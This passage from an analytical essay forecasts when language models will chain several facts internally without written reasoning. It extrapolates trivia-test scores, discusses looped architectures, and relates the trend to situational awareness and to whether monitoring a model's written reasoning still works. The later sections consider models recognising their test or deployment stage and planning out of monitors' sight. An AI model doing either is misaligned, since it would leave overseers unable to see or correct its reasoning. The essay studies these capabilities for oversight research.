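| Two | GPT-4, 9.7% | Gemini 3 Pro without filler, 46% | December 2028 |
| Two | GPT-4, 9.7% | Claude Opus 4 with filler, 31% | End of 2029 |
| Three | GPT-4, 3.9% | Gemini 3 Pro with filler, 34% | November 2028 |
| Three | GPT-4, assumed to be 1% without guessing | Gemini 3 Pro with filler, 34% | October 2027 |
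| Three | GPT-4, 3.9% | Gemini 3 Pro without filler, 18% | October 2031 |

The predicted dates for the same ability differ by two years for two-hop reasoning and by four years for three-hop reasoning. A line through two points always fits perfectly, so the quality of the fit gives no sign of this disagreement.

One weakness of the extrapolation is its starting point. GPT-4's 3.9% on three-hop questions could be the result of guessing, and log-odds magnify small differences near zero. If GPT-4 could really answer only 1% of the questions, models improved faster than the line shows, and the predicted date is a year earlier.

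The line's end point is no more reliable. OpenAI made the first model and Google the second, so the line mixes a change over time with a difference between companies. Among Anthropic's models, Opus 4 beat the later Opus 4.5, so a line through those two would fall. Gemini's lead also depends on the choice of facts. When Greenblatt restricted the two-hop questions to better-known facts, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52% while Gemini fell from 60% to 53%. He suspects that Gemini is unusually good at recalling who won awards, and he puts the chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated its scores at a little under 10%.

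### Longer chains

The method fails at four hops because every model in Greenblatt's test scored at or near chance, where log-odds mostly reflect guessing. A forecaster in early 2026 could have extrapolated trends for two and three hops but not for four.

Results with the facts in the prompt might have given some warning. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 tables of every possible answer to each step, so the model only had to follow matching entries across the tables. With repeats, it followed two and three hops perfectly and four hops more than 75% of the time. The model could evidently carry out four steps in a row when it did not have to recall the facts, which suggests that it was closer to doing four hops from memory than its near-chance score implied.

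The two-hop and three-hop trend lines predict scores of about 77% and 52% for a model released in September 2026, as Astra was. Subramani used different questions, so his scores aren't directly comparable, but Astra's 70% on four-step questions and 62% on five-step questions suggest that it is well above the trend.

The number of hops is also only a rough measure of difficulty. One of Subramani's questions asks for the most famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used to make sake. Astra answered correctly every time, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A longer version adds two hops by describing sake only as the national drink of a country with a certain flag. Astra still answered correctly every time, although it failed on 30% of attempts at the four-hop question about Belgrade's airport. If familiar links add almost no difficulty and obscure ones add a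 lot, a prediction that a model will manage a certain number of hops by a certain date is not very precise.

### When the design of the network changes

Extrapolation assumes that whatever drove past improvement will continue at a similar pace. Looped networks could break that assumption. In a September 2026 article, Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model design, describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs every token through its 22 layers twice, so it takes 44 sequential steps with the parameters of 22 layers. A trend fitted to parameter counts would not account for the extra steps.

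Looping through 22 layers twice takes about as much computation as one pass through 44 different layers, although it saves memory. Nanbeige's developers found that further passes brought only small gains and made training slower and less stable. Developers therefore probably could not keep raising the number of hops just by looping more.

Small experiments can also mislead about looping. Raschka describes a 2025 design called Mixture-of-Recursions, in which a small added network decides how many times each token goes through a shared group of layers. An ordinary transformer did better at the smallest size tested, 135 million parameters, but the looped design caught up at larger sizes and often outperformed it.

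Raschka thinks it is highly likely that Astra loops, as reported, but he credits most of the model's quality to better training methods and data. He points out that OpenAI's statement that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's would also be true of a model with twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4.

Forecasts depend more on why Astra improved than on how much it improved. If it gained mainly from a one-time increase in depth, the next models should improve from a higher starting point at roughly the old rate. If it gained mainly from training, the rate itself may have risen. One new model can't settle which is true. The statement that depth at most doubled weighs slightly against the depth explanation, because that seems a small change compared with an advance from near chance on two hops to four or five hops.

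### What acting on unseen knowledge would take

Tests on chains of trivia stand in for a broader worry, that a model might act on knowledge that isn't in its prompt without its output showing that it did. Berglund and colleagues studied the chatbot descriptions to forecast one form of this, situational awareness. They define a model as situationally aware if it knows in detail how developers build, test and deploy models like it, can tell which of these stages it is in, and knows that this knowledge applies to itself. They illustrate the last condition with an imaginary Brad Pitt who has lost his memory. He reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine, but he doesn't take it because he doesn't know that he is Brad Pitt.

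A forecast of this ability has to cover at least three things that Greenblatt's questions do not test. The model must use descriptions it read in training, such as an account of how a type of test works. It must recognise its own situation from a prompt that does not state it. It must often connect the two through several steps, since the prompt may share no words with the relevant document. In one of Berglund and colleagues' examples, a model that has read a paper about a dataset later sees a single unlabelled item from it, and must work out where the item came from before the paper can help.

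If a task needs every one of these abilities, the weakest one limits the result. In a hypothetical example, a model recognises its situation 95% of the time, completes the necessary chain 95% of the time, and acts on a remembered description 10% of the time. If the three are independent, it succeeds about 9% of the time, and raising the first two rates to 100% would increase that only to 10%. A forecast based on the ability that is growing fastest would be far too high.

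It is also unclear how well trivia represents the reasoning that matters. A reader asked Greenblatt for a realistic case in which a model would need to combine facts it had never seen together. He answered that multi-hop failure probably reflects a general weakness in what a network can do in one forward pass, and that it is not clear what chain length would correspond to planning something harmful. He expected the facts needed for such planning to be more closely associated than those in his questions. Closely associated facts are easier to combine, so scores on unrelated trivia may understate what models can do with connected knowledge.

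The implications for oversight are equally hard to infer from a score. Readers of the post on Astra's time horizon disagreed about whether monitoring a model's written reasoning still works. One thought even a few minutes' worth of hidden planning would make written reasoning an unreliable guide. Another thought competent monitoring could still work at the current level but was more worried about the trend.

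### Whether the abilities rise together

Berglund and colleagues expected the components of situational awareness to grow with scale. Larger models learn a more detailed picture of the world from their training text, including earlier language models, the companies that make them and the hardware they run on. They argued that this picture might eventually include which model the network itself is, since that would make it more accurate. They also cite Grosse and colleagues, who traced models' outputs back to the training documents that influenced them. These links grew more sophisticated as models got larger, so that a document could affect an answer without sharing its wording. Both the argument and the finding fit the rise in chatbot accuracy with size.

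A simpler reason to expect the abilities to rise together is that they all require the model to recall something it learned, and recall improves with both parameters and training text. Astra's gains over GPT-5.5 were also broad. It did at least as well on 33 of the 37 sets of tasks, with an average gain of almost 20 points.

The gains were uneven, however. Astra's accuracy rose from 44% to 100% on causal reasoning, but only from 81% to 89% and from 69% to 78% on two sets of questions from British school-leaving exams, which rely more on stored knowledge. Errors on the exam questions fell by about 30–40%. Accuracy improved most on tasks that need several consecutive steps. Such improvements would help with chains of reasoning, but would not by themselves make a remembered description influence what a model does.

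Increasing parameter count alone would take a very long time to close that gap. Between 0.4 billion and 175 billion parameters, GPT-3's accuracy in the chatbot experiments rose from 10% to 37%, or about 0.63 in log-odds for every tenfold increase in size. If that trend continued, reaching 90% would require a model about 21,000 times as large as the largest GPT-3, with almost 4 quadrillion parameters. In the teacher experiments of Meinke and Evans, the effect of the statements grew by about 0.08 nats for every tenfold increase in model size. A model that fully followed the statements would show an effect of about 3.6 nats, which the trend would reach only after 39 more tenfold increases.

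No such model will ever exist, and the calculation mainly shows that size was the wrong variable to extrapolate. In the same experiments, the smaller Llama-2 model showed a stronger effect than any plausible increase in size would have given GPT-3, because it was better trained. Extrapolating from size was also misleading for chains of facts. Comparisons by model size published in 2024 suggested that immediate answers would improve slowly, but models from the next two years did much better.

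Reverse recall and reasoning from facts taught by fine-tuning could catch up in the same way, but current trends don't show when. GPT-3 models of every size showed no sign of reverse recall in the test with invented celebrities, so there is no trend to extrapolate. In 2024, models failed almost completely to chain two invented facts, and no known study has repeated the test on a 2026 model.

The two cases conflict less when we consider what kind of knowledge a model would have to act on. Thousands of documents describe in varied words how companies train and test language models, often alongside related facts. Models should be able to use that knowledge as they use facts about Mozart or the Danube, which they now combine much more easily than they did in 2023. A detail that appears in a single paper is closer to the invented spouses, which models could recite but not use. Models also get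 many more opportunities to combine widely discussed facts during training, the route that Evans suggested. If this is right, the ability to act on unseen knowledge will spread from common knowledge to rare knowledge as models improve, and a test of only one kind will misjudge how far it has spread.
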